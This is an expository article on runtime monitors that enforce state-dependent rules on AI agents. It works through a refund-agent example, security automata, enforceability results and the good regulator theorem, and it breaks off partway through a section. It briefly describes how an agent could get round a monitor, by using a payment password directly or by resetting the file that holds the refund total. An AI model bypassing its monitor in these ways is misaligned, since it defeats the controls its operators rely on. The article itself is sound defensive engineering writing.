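# Explicit state models for enforcing state-dependent action constraints in AI agents

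## What is a state-dependent action constraint?

A state-dependent action constraint is a rule that permits an action in some situations and forbids it in others. For example, a bank clerk may pay out cash only after checking the customer's identity. Enforcing such rules has become a problem in computing because companies now let AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next, issue refunds, change bookings and run commands on a computer. A developer can write the rule into the agent's instructions, but the model may not follow it. The developer can also place a separate program between the agent and its tools to check each action before it takes effect. That program needs information about the situation, because the action alone does not determine whether it is allowed.

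### How an agent acts

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into a language model, a tool runner and a runtime that connects the two. The model takes in text and returns text. The runtime searches the returned text for a tool call, which is the name of a function with its arguments, for instance "issue a refund, order 2, $100". The tool runner executes the call and returns an output, such as a confirmation or an error message. The runtime adds the call and its output to the text that the model receives next, and the loop repeats. Because the model only proposes the refund and ordinary software carries it out, a check can be added between the two steps.

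Executing a tool call usually changes stored values. In the formal description by Kamath and colleagues, the tool runner takes a call and the current values that the tools keep, such as order records and account balances, and produces an output and new values. The model can see those values only through the outputs. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline, works the same way. Its database is hidden from both agent and customer, and the agent can read or change it only through tool calls. The tools enforce some of the company's rules, for example by returning an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but they don't enforce all of them. The airline's policy sets a free baggage allowance by membership tier and cabin class, yet the booking tool relies on the agent to enter how many bags the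 customer must pay for. Such a rule holds only if the agent follows it or another component enforces it.

For these rules, the state is the set of facts about the agent's past actions and surroundings that determine whether an action is allowed. It leaves out most of what is in the database. For example, an order record includes a shirt's colour, but no refund rule depends on it. A state model explicitly records the relevant facts and defines how each event changes them.

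### The refund example

Consider a customer-service agent for an online shop. It may issue a refund only if

- (A) the agent has verified the customer's identity earlier in the session,
- (B) the order's status in the shop's database is "delivered", and
- (C) refunds in the session, including the proposed one, total at most $500.

Rules A and B closely resemble rules in τ-bench's shop policy, which Kamath and colleagues reprint. That policy requires the agent to first locate the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. It also allows the agent to accept a return only if the order's status is "delivered". Similarly, the refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade agents' runs, must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, and confirm eligibility before moving any money. Rule C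 is an invented spending limit.

The three rules need three kinds of state. Rule A depends on a past event, which a single yes-or-no entry can record. The entry is "no" when the session opens and changes to "yes" only after a check succeeds, so a lookup that ends in "user not found" leaves it at "no".

Rule B depends on a fact held outside the agent. The order can arrive while the agent is idle, and nothing the customer types can change its status. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test scripts, the agent tells a customer that his order was delivered, but he insists that it is still pending and that he can see this in his account.

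Rule C depends on a running total that must be updated after every refund. Suppose *v* is the yes-or-no entry, *d*(*o*) is the status of order *o*, and *c* is the number of dollars refunded so far. A refund of *x* dollars on order *o* is permissible exactly when *v* = yes, *d*(*o*) = delivered and *c* + *x* ≤ 500. After the refund goes through, *c* becomes *c* + *x*.

A short session shows the rules at work. The middle columns give the state just before each action.

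| Step | Proposed action | Identity verified | Order status | Refunded so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $100, order 1 | no | delivered | $0 | block (rule A) |
| 2 | Verify identity (succeeds) | no | – | $0 | allow |
| 3 | Refund $100, order 1 | yes | delivered | $0 | allow |
| 4 | Refund $100, order 2 | yes | processed | $100 | block (rule B) |
| 5 | Refund $350, order 3 | yes | delivered | $100 | allow |
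| 6 | Refund $100, order 2 | yes | delivered | $450 | block (rule C) |

Steps 1 and 3 contain the same call but get opposite verdicts. Steps 4 and 6 also contain the same call, and both are denied, but for different reasons. At step 4, order 2 has not arrived. By step 6 it has, but the session has only $50 left.

By contrast, the rule "never delete the customer table" needs no state. The checking program can decide from the call alone, without memory or access to the database, and the verdict is the same no matter how many calls came before. Small changes of wording can move a rule from one class to the other. "No single refund above $500" needs no state, since the amount is in the call, but it is much weaker than C because an agent could issue ten refunds of $499 without breaking it.

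State-dependent constraints also arise outside customer service. The running example in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that works at a computer's command line. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the upload command again. The two upload commands are identical, but a checker has to allow the first and refuse the second because the file now contains confidential data.

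Real policies are less tidy than the refund example. Rule A doesn't restrict whose order the agent refunds, so a customer could prove her identity and then request a refund for a stranger's purchase. When Kamath and colleagues formalized the corresponding τ-bench rule, they required that an earlier identity lookup had succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the person identified. A rule that seems to concern only past events therefore also depends on facts in the database. Other τ-bench policies mix in further conditions. The agent may call the tool for exchanging an order only once, and any flight reservation can be cancelled within 24 hours of booking, so checking that rule requires the current time.

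### Traces, policies and safety properties

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions and the results it received. The term comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that deals with checking systems while they run or from records of their runs. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, defines an event as any observation about a system and a trace as a finite sequence of events. Whoever sets up the checking chooses which events to record, and that choice limits what can be checked afterwards. A trace that lists only the names of the tools the agent called is enough to check a crude version of rule A, but not rule C, because it leaves out the amounts. Kamath and colleagues record the inputs and output of each call along with information about the tools' own data at that step, which is enough to check all three refund rules.

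A policy is the set of rules that the checking program enforces. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" also means an agent's own way of choosing actions, for which "strategy" is the safer word.) Bartocci and colleagues separate the written rule, which they call a specification, from the property it describes, which is the set of acceptable traces. The distinction matters when the rule is in English. Rule C, for example, leaves open whether a refund that the payment company rejects counts towards the $500, so it fits at least two sets of traces, and a programmer who writes the checker has to pick one.

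Rules A, B and C are all safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that can only be violated at a definite point in a trace, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. If the agent pays first and verifies the customer a minute later, the trace still breaks the rule. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that must never turn yellow directly after red. Every opening stretch of an acceptable trace is also acceptable, so the first unacceptable stretch ends with the step that broke the rule.

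"Every eligible customer eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because no finite trace violates it; the refund might still come later. A violation of a safety property happens at a particular action, so there is always an action to block. Blocking only that action is not always enough, because an earlier action may already have made a violation unavoidable. A shield is a monitor that also blocks those earlier actions.

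### The reference monitor

The idea of a separate component that checks every action is more than fifty years old. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel for a research plan. Anderson (1972) reported the panel's work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Existing defences kept outsiders out, but the panel worried about legitimate users writing programs to reach data above their clearance. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do.

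Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, set three requirements for any implementation. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing. It must always be invoked, because any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus and need the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson went further and equated this last requirement with being capable of proof.

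Real systems of the time fell short. On the HIS 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But when the program needed input or output, it called the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check suspended. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine. Anderson also considered a number of successful break-in exercises sufficient evidence that it protected itself poorly.

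The requirements apply to AI agents with little change. If an agent can issue refunds through the shop's tool and also has a password for the payment company's website, it can bypass a monitor that checks only the tool. If the agent can write to the file where the monitor keeps the running total, it can reset the total to zero. Size is less of a concern in the refund example because the monitor needs only one yes-or-no entry, one database lookup and one sum.

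The role of state has changed. Anderson described permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing. A cell depends only on who is requesting access and to what, so the permissions in it can't depend on what the program did five minutes earlier.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as an initial state, a function that decides on each request, and a function that updates the state after each step of the agent. The update might, for example, withdraw a tool once the agent has read text from an untrusted source. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how a monitor handles each proposed call. The monitor holds the call, computes the state that would follow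 from it, and applies the policy to that projected state. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one. If the policy blocks it, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation, so that the agent can try something else. At step 6 of the refund session, the projected total is $550, so the monitor blocks the call. The total stays at $450, and the agent could still offer $50.

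Commercial policy engines, including one from Amazon Web Services that Sistla and colleagues discuss, also sit between the agent and its tools in this way. All such designs rest on the assumption, stated by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, that an attacker may influence the instructions and data that reach the agent but cannot bypass or disable the monitor or change its policy. Whoever deploys the monitor must ensure that this holds. Anderson's design also depended on the system having positively identified every user. The refund monitor has the same weakness at rule A. If the identity check accepts an impostor, the monitor will allow the impostor's refund.

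### Watching and blocking

A program that receives every event can either report a rule violation or prevent it. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) uses this difference to distinguish runtime verification from runtime enforcement. In runtime verification, the monitor analyses events and flags violations without affecting the system's behaviour. In runtime enforcement, it anticipates incorrect behaviour and counters it before it happens. Falcone (2010), in *You Should Better Enforce than Verify*, recommended enforcement as an extension of verification. Bartocci and colleagues warn that the word "monitoring" is used loosely, since some researchers take it to imply interaction with the system and others do not. The monitors for AI agents described above all block actions that would break a rule.

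Runtime verification and enforcement both need the state. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes checking a trace against a rule about the sequence of events as the defining task of runtime verification, and even a program that only reports on rule C has to add up the refunds. The two approaches differ in timing. A verifier can check the day's traces at night and report to the shop that the agent paid an unidentified customer $300 at 2:15, after the money has gone. An enforcing monitor has to decide while the call is waiting, before the tool has returned any output, using the information available about the order at that moment.

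Mistakes also do more harm in enforcement. When a monitor blocks a legitimate action (a false positive), a customer who is owed $100 does not get it. The same mistake in a nightly report wastes a few minutes of an employee's time.

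## Why does enforcement need a model of the state?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built monitors to enforce constraints on programs that learn by trial and error, including a simulated robot and a player of an Atari game. They say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They argue that no method can avoid this when the environment's state determines what is permitted, because without such a model nobody could tell a permitted action from a forbidden one. Their one-sentence argument is correct, but it proves the need for less than the word "model" suggests.

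### Two situations that look the same

Suppose a rule permits an action in situation *s*₁ and forbids it in situation *s*₂, but a filter receives identical information in both. The filter then returns the same verdict in both, so it either allows a violation in *s*₂ or blocks a legitimate action in *s*₁.

Steps 1 and 3 of the refund session are such a pair, because the same call occurs before and after the identity check. A filter that receives only the call must give the same answer both times, so it either allows a refund to an unidentified person or blocks a refund to an identified one.

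Randomizing the decision doesn't help, because a filter that allows the call with probability *p* does so in both situations. It errs with probability *p* in *s*₂ and 1 − *p* in *s*₁, so the two error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is. More computing power doesn't help either. The proof puts no limit on how the filter processes its input, so it also applies to a large language model that receives only the call. The filter could pause and ask an employee whether the customer has shown identification, but then it would be using information beyond the call.

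The proof only requires the filter's input to differ when the correct verdict differs, so the refund monitor can still ignore a shirt's colour.

### How much must the monitor remember?

Rules A (identity) and C (the $500 session total) depend on what the agent has already done, so the monitor needs to remember some of the session, though not all of it. The Myhill–Nerode theorem from automata theory gives a standard criterion for which histories the monitor must distinguish. Two histories can share a memory state exactly when every possible continuation would get the same verdicts after both. If some continuation is permissible after only one of them, a monitor that merged them would face the dilemma above.

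For rules A and C, the states can be counted. This assumes that refunds are whole dollars, that the smallest is $1, and that every refund the monitor allows goes through. Before verification, the monitor has blocked every refund, so all histories up to that point have the same permitted futures and need only one state. After verification, only the total refunded so far matters. Totals of $100 and $450 need different states because a $400 refund is permissible after the first but not the second. In general, for two totals *c* < *c*′, a refund of 500 − *c* dollars is permissible after *c* and forbidden after *c*′. The total ranges from $0 to $500, so there are 501 states after verification and one before it.

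The unverified state also has to differ from each of those 501. A $1 refund separates it from every total up to $499. At $500 the monitor blocks all refunds, just as it does before verification, so no single refund tells the two apart. But the sequence "verify, then refund $1" is permissible from the unverified state and not from $500. The monitor therefore needs 502 states. (A textbook automaton that also reads traces in which a violation has already happened needs one more. A monitor that blocks violations never reaches it.)

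A programmer can store the 502 states in ten bits instead of listing them, using a yes-or-no flag for verification and a counter from 0 to 500 for the dollars refunded. The flag and counter have 1,002 possible combinations, but 500 of these never occur because they pair an unverified customer with money already refunded. The number of states also depends on which actions are possible. If the shop refunded only multiples of $50, the monitor would need 12 states, and if it refunded to the cent, the monitor would need 50,002. The number of possible histories has no limit, however, because a customer can ask any number of questions between two refunds.

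### Monitors that keep part of the history

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it keeps only part of the execution history. His main case is a monitor that remembers which events have occurred, but not their order or how often each one happened. Such a monitor can enforce several established security policies. Under the Chinese Wall policy, for example, a consultant who has opened one company's files may not open a competitor's, so the monitor only needs to know which files the consultant has opened. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that has read untrustworthy data may no longer write to trustworthy files. The rule that withdraws a tool after an AI agent has read text from an untrusted source works in much the same way.

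Fong also proved that such a monitor cannot enforce some policies. For example, suppose a policy permits only the event sequences *abcd* and *badc*, along with their prefixes. Only *c* may follow *ab*, and only *d* may follow *ba*, but the monitor has stored the same set in both cases. A monitor that accepts both permitted sequences therefore also accepts the forbidden *abdc*.

In the refund example, a set of events is enough for rule A, which depends only on whether the set contains a successful identity check. It is not enough for rule C, because one $100 refund on order 1 and five such refunds produce the same set, but another $100 refund is allowed only in the first case. As Fong points out, this depends on how the monitor records events. If every event includes its position in the sequence, no two events are the same and the set contains the full history. A set of refunds with unique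 payment numbers would therefore be enough for rule C, but the monitor would have to store every refund instead of one sum.

For a summary of the history to serve as a monitor's memory, Fong requires that any two histories with the same summary still have the same summary after the same next event. A running total of refunds meets this requirement, but a record of only whether the session has refunded more than $250 does not. Totals of $100 and $200 are both recorded as "no". After another $100 refund, the first should still be "no" and the second should become "yes", but the monitor cannot work out which applies from the old entry and the new refund.

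Fong's results rank summaries of the history by the policies they can enforce. A summary that distinguishes more histories can enforce more policies, so the full history ranks highest and no memory ranks lowest. Some summaries in between cannot be ranked against each other. For example, stack inspection, a check used in the Java runtime, uses only the procedure calls still in progress. It can enforce "no *b* while *a* is running", which a set of past events cannot, but it cannot enforce "no *b* once *a* has happened", because *a* leaves the call stack when it finishes.

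### The execution path

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that run many AI agents. It argues that a company should govern an agent's execution path, meaning the sequence of its steps with their inputs and outputs. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send emails, and neither step looks wrong alone, but an agent that reads the database and then sends an email may be leaking data.

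In this framework, a policy is a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed action, and a record shared across all the company's agents. It returns the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action proposed. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the framework, because they make some paths less likely without blocking any.

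A path can run to thousands of steps, so Kaptein and colleagues replace it with a few values that the monitor updates as the agent acts, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a human has given approval, and the number of steps taken. These values work like the flag and counter in the refund example. According to the paper, replacing the path this way loses nothing for any of its eight example policies. One of the eight, an information barrier between a bank's advisers and its traders, also needs the shared record, because restricted information can reach an agent through another agent.

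Another of their examples, a rule about permitted operating hours, is harder to accept. They class it as depending only on the agent, so the monitor can check it once before the task begins. But the time is part of the state. An agent that starts at 4:55 could still be sending emails at 6:00, and a monitor that checked the time only at the start would not detect this.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing a monitor of this kind, and they acknowledge that its scores are severity ratings not yet calibrated against real violations. Their central claim, that a rule about earlier steps can only be enforced at runtime, therefore rests on logic. The claim needs qualifying, because a company can also prevent the leak by taking away the agent's email tool, although the agent then can't send legitimate emails either.

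### Other ways to get the information

The indistinguishability argument shows that the verdict must depend on information that separates the two situations. An explicit flag and counter are one way to supply that information, but there are several others.

The monitor could avoid storing totals by rereading the whole log each time the agent proposes a refund, looking for a successful identity check and adding up the payments. Fong's most general monitor works from the full history in this way. The verdicts are the same, but each decision takes more work as the session gets longer. Rereading the log at each of 1,000 steps means reading about 500,000 entries. The monitor also still needs rules for how each event changes the total, so it rebuilds the state model for every decision and then discards it.

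**Querying the environment.** If the relevant fact is stored somewhere, the monitor can look it up. Alshiekh and colleagues did this for the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out but may not surface if it has plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. Their monitor gets the depth, oxygen and number of divers from the game simulator. They note that a monitor needs no memory if the rule concerns only the present situation and the latest observation contains everything relevant about it. But one of their rules forbids a simulated robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot's current position doesn't show how long it has been there, so something has to count the steps. In the shop, a payment system that keeps a total for each session could supply the number for rule C, so the monitor wouldn't need its own counter.

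**Learning a representation.** A neural network trained to approve or block calls, or a language-model judge that reads the conversation, might learn to separate verified from unverified customers without anyone defining a flag. The proof allows for this but doesn't guarantee it. A network can receive the right information and fail to use it. It also has no "$450" entry that an engineer could compare with the payment records.

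A filter that receives only the call can enforce rule C only by blocking every refund. If it allows a refund of any amount even once, the agent can repeat the identical call until the total passes $500. A ban makes sense for deleting the customer table, which the agent never has a good reason to do, but banning refunds would defeat the purpose of a refund agent. Kaptein and colleagues account for this by maximizing the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations below a limit, so blocking every task produces no violations but also earns no value.

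**Undoing actions afterwards.** The shop could let every refund through and reverse the wrong ones overnight, but it would need the same information as the monitor to identify them. The delay can help, since the payment company may have confirmed by then which refunds went through. Still, the shop would be enforcing a weaker rule, that wrong refunds get reversed, and this fails if the customer has emptied the account. A leak of a document can't be undone at all, because nobody can make the recipient forget what it said. Kaptein and colleagues treat checking after the fact as a fallback for companies that receive an agent's logs but cannot intercept its actions.

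### The good regulator theorem

A much older result seems to show that a model is necessary after all. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes under control, such as an airport's control tower. They claimed that their theorem makes model-making compulsory.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the situation *S* and the regulator's action *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs. If a regulator's actions in some situation sometimes led to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes to *z*₂, shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the distribution more uneven and lower the entropy.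 A successful regulator's entropy is already at its minimum, so all the actions it takes in a given situation must lead to the same outcome, and it needs only one of them. The simplest successful regulator therefore always takes the same action in the same situation, which makes its action a function of the situation. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

The indistinguishability argument shows that enforcement must lead to different actions in situations with different correct verdicts. The theorem shows nearly the reverse, that the same situation leads to the same action. For example, a filter that blocks every refund counts as a successful regulator, because the outcome is always "no refund" and the entropy is therefore zero. It also counts as a model of the shop, because its verdict is a constant function of the situation, even though it contains no information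 about any customer.

Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, conclude that the paper therefore doesn't prove the claim in its title, that every good regulator must be a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, so a regulator that just copies its input to its output would qualify as a model. Even with this repaired, he argues, the theorem shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it first works out the state and then acts on it, not that it does so internally.

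Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model:

- It must make optimal decisions.
- Some information arrives early and has to be kept until the decision.
- Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as possible.
- Later information can pose enough different problems that any difference in what the regulator should believe about the system matters for at least one of them.

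Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to the regulator's probabilities for each possible state of the system, given what it learned early on. Rule C fits this pattern well because the trace comes first, the proposed refund comes later, and for any two different totals, some refund amount is permissible after one but not the other. The smallest sufficient memory must therefore preserve the total, as the 502-state count also showed. If storage is plentiful, the third condition fails and the monitor can keep the log instead.

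The internal model principle, from control theory, is a more rigorous relative of the theorem. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under certain assumptions, contain a working copy of whatever generates them. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both results define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one also qualify. Virgo and colleagues accept something close to this objection. In their own version of the theorem, they prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, but they add that the beliefs may be trivial and that the observer supplies the interpretation.

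An engineer can test a flag and a counter completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. That is a better reason to write the state down than these theorems, which don't require it.

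## How does a runtime monitor track state, and what can it enforce?

The usual mathematical description of a monitor that tracks state is the security automaton, which Schneider presented in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of possible events, and a transition function that gives the next state for a current state and an event. The function can have gaps. If it gives no next state for an event, the automaton rejects that event. (Schneider also allows several possible next states. The monitor then keeps the set of all states the automaton could be in, and rejects an event that would leave the set empty.)

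His first example is the policy that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. It allows sending a message in the starting state but has no transition for it from "file read". All other events do not change the state.

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each step, it checks whether the automaton has a transition for that step from its current state. If so, the step goes ahead and the automaton follows the transition. Otherwise, the monitor terminates the program. Terminating a refund agent for requesting $10 too much would be excessive, so monitors for AI agents usually refuse the call and let the agent try something else. Schneider also considered this variant, concluding that a monitor that can either terminate the program or notify it of the error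 can enforce exactly the same policies as one that can only terminate it.

How well a monitor enforces a rule depends heavily on how the designer defines the events. "Send" has to include every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be buried deep in the program. Likewise, a shop whose agent can issue gift cards probably has to count them as refunds.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

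Schneider proved that a monitor limited to observing a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties. The proof starts from the information available to the monitor when it must decide whether to halt the program.

The monitor observes one run at a time, so it can only enforce policies that judge each run separately. It can't exactly enforce "Refund decisions must not depend on the customer's surname", because a session in which Ms Jones gets no refund doesn't show whether Ms Smith would have got one. Schneider's example is information flow, where a policy depends on whether an output would have been different if a secret had been different. In such cases, a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking every call that would show the agent a surname.

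The monitor also has to allow or block each action without information about later ones. Suppose a policy requires payment for every item shipped, in either order, and the agent tries to ship an item it hasn't charged for. A later charge would make the run acceptable, but the agent might stop before then, and the monitor can't make it continue. The monitor therefore has to block the shipment, which also blocks runs that would have ended acceptably. It can avoid these false positives only if, under the policy, an unacceptable run can never become acceptable again.

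Finally, the monitor can reject a run only at a particular step, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property, as Schneider pointed out. For example, the policy that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But halting the program cannot prevent the violation, because the clock keeps running. If the limit is in program steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps.

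### Turning rule A into an automaton

For complicated rules, drawing the automaton by hand is error-prone. An engineer can instead write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and have a program build the automaton. Four operators are enough for the refund example. At any step of a trace,

- G *p* ("always") means that *p* holds now and at every later step,
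- F *p* ("eventually") means that *p* holds now or at some later step,
- *p* U *q* ("until") means that *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every step before that, and
- O *p* ("once") means that *p* holds now or held at some earlier step.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) uses a version of the logic with time limits on the operators, so F≤3 *p* means "*p* holds within three time units".

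Rule A, that a refund requires an earlier identity check, becomes G (refund → O verified), where "verified" stands for a check that succeeded. The formula "(not refund) U verified" would be too strict because "until" requires the verification to happen eventually, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would break the rule. Logicians use a "weak until" that drops this requirement.

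The compilation takes four steps.

1. List the events that matter. Here they are "verified", "refund" and "anything else".
2. Find the parts of the formula that refer to other steps. Apart from the outer G, which just says to repeat the check at every event, the only one is "O verified". It is true now if the current event is "verified" or if it was true one event ago, so a single bit that starts at "no" is enough to keep track of it.
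3. Make each value of the bit a state, which gives "unverified" and "verified".
4. Fill in the transitions. From "unverified", a successful check leads to "verified", a refund has no transition because it would make the formula false, and anything else changes nothing. From "verified", every event leads back to "verified".

This method doesn't suit rule C, which limits refunds to $500 per session, because the logic has no arithmetic and a formula would have to list the combinations of amounts that exceed the limit. Schneider instead stores the state in variables and writes each transition as a condition with an update. For rule C, the variable is the running total *c* from the refund example. A refund of *x* dollars has the condition *c* + *x* ≤ 500 and adds *x* to *c*, and other events don't change *c*. A refund that would exceed the limit fails the condition, so it has no transition.

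The following session runs both automata together. It leaves out rule B by assuming that both orders have arrived.

| Event | State before (rule A, rule C) | Proposed action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unverified, $0 | Refund $200, order 7 | block (rule A) |
| 2 | unverified, $0 | Verify identity (fails) | allow |
| 3 | unverified, $0 | Verify identity (succeeds) | allow |
| 4 | verified, $0 | Refund $300, order 7 | allow |
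| 5 | verified, $300 | Refund $250, order 8 | block (rule C) |
| 6 | verified, $300 | Refund $200, order 8 | allow |

The session ends in the state "verified, $500". Under Schneider's strict scheme it would have ended at event 1.

Letting the agent continue creates a problem that his scheme avoids. At event 1, the counter alone would accept the $200 refund and move to $200. If the two automata updated independently, the counter would include $200 that the shop never paid. It would then reach $500 at event 4, and the monitor would wrongly block event 6. Neither automaton may therefore move until both have accepted the event. At events 2 and 3, the agent may propose the same call, and only the tool's output shows whether the check succeeded, so the monitor has to update rule A's state after the call has run.

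### Satisfied, violated or still open

At any point in a session, a monitor can give one of three verdicts on a rule. The rule is violated if no continuation of the trace can satisfy it, and satisfied if every continuation does. Otherwise, the rule is still open.

Rule A is open at the start of the session. A successful identity check permanently satisfies it, and the monitor could then stop checking it. Rule C is never permanently satisfied. Even at a total of exactly $500 it is still open, because one more dollar would violate it. To decide whether to block an action, the monitor only needs to check whether that action would change an open verdict to "violated".

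The rule "the agent must eventually notify the customer", or F notify, is open until the notification and satisfied afterwards. Like the promise of an eventual refund, it is never violated, so a monitor that only blocks actions never has a reason to block one. A version that covers every refund, G (refund → F notify), stays open forever because another refund could follow any notification.

The rule that an agent must notify the customer after a refund becomes a safety property if it has a deadline. Suppose the notification must be among the next three tool calls after the refund. The monitor lets two other calls through, then refuses everything except the notification. But the agent can still stop making calls, which leaves the customer uninformed without breaking the rule. The monitor can only keep the agent from doing other work until it notifies the customer, which helps only if the agent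 has other work to do.

### Events that the monitor cannot prevent

A deadline of ten minutes would suit the customer better than one of three tool calls, but a clock tick would then be the event that breaks the rule. Basin and colleagues distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Clock ticks and administrative changes made elsewhere in the system are in the second group.

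A monitor can enforce a policy that forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. It controls neither the failure nor the clock, but it can refuse the login. If a policy instead requires a delivery within three time units of each request, the monitor has to accept a request followed by three clock ticks, since the delivery could still arrive in time. If a fourth tick comes before the delivery, the monitor detects the violation but can't prevent it.

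Unlike Schneider, who gave only a necessary condition, Basin and colleagues state exactly when a policy is enforceable in this setting. Every violation must already be irreparable at some event the monitor could have prevented. It must also be possible to compute whether a finite trace is still permissible, and the policy must accept the empty trace. If the policy is a deterministic automaton with finitely many states, the main check is a simple search for a reachable state in which an unpreventable event leads to a violation. If there is one, blocking can't enforce the policy.

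Such a check would catch a mistake that is easy to make when writing the shop's rules. The monitor can't enforce "No order under fraud review may have received a refund", because the fraud team can open a review after the refund and the monitor can't stop them. It can enforce "No refunds on an order once it is under review", because only a refund can break that rule and the monitor can block refunds. Rule B is enforceable for the same reason, even though the monitor can't control when an order arrives.

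In general, the check can take a lot of computation. Basin and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete for finite automata that may have several possible next states, and EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with time limits, so the worst cases are probably infeasible for long formulas. If the automaton also has an unlimited stack, no algorithm can decide every case. The refund rules are far too small for these limits to matter.

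### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor could also send the notification itself. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can change the sequence of actions instead of only cutting it off. Its truncation automaton is essentially Schneider's halting monitor. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

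All these monitors must meet two requirements. The resulting sequence of actions must obey the policy, and a sequence that already obeyed it must keep its meaning. How much the extra powers help depends on the second requirement. If the monitor must pass on each action of an acceptable run before it looks at the next, and the program could attempt any sequence of actions, then all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. To enforce any other property, a monitor would have to alter some sequence that violates the policy so far but that the program could still make acceptable through later actions. If the program then did so, the monitor would already have altered an acceptable run.

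The result changes if the monitor can delay actions, as an edit automaton can. It can then enforce any property of finite runs that a program can check, by withholding actions until the sequence so far satisfies the property and then releasing them. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a customer may take apples and pay for them in either order, but the automaton lets neither action take effect until the customer has attempted both.

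An AI agent can't work this way throughout, because it needs each tool's output to choose its next step. If the monitor withheld an order lookup, the agent would wait for a status that never came. Ligatti and colleagues make the same point about interactive programs. But the monitor could hold back actions whose results the agent doesn't need immediately. For example, it could queue a refund, tell the agent so, and release the payment once the agent has written a notification to send the customer with it. If the session ends before then, the monitor discards the refund, so no customer receives money without being told.

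A monitor can safely add an action when repeating it does no harm. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. The monitor can add "show ticket to the driver" as soon as somebody boards, because showing a ticket twice is pointless but allowed. Similarly, it can add a standard email after each refund, since a second notice from the agent would be a minor nuisance. But if it added a refund that the agent also issued, the shop would lose money. The monitor also needs the means to perform the action, such as the password for the email system.

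An even simpler solution may be to rely on the shop's refund tool to send the notification. Ligatti and colleagues show that a halting monitor can enforce more than safety properties if something else restricts what the program can do. In their example, the rule is that all files must eventually be closed. A tool has rewritten every program to close its files on exit, so the monitor can allow a program to open a file. Similarly, if the refund tool always sends a receipt, the monitor can allow the refund.

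### Why automata multiply, and how to limit it

A policy usually has more than one rule. A single automaton that tracks all the rules needs a state for each combination of their states, so ten rules with three states each can require up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

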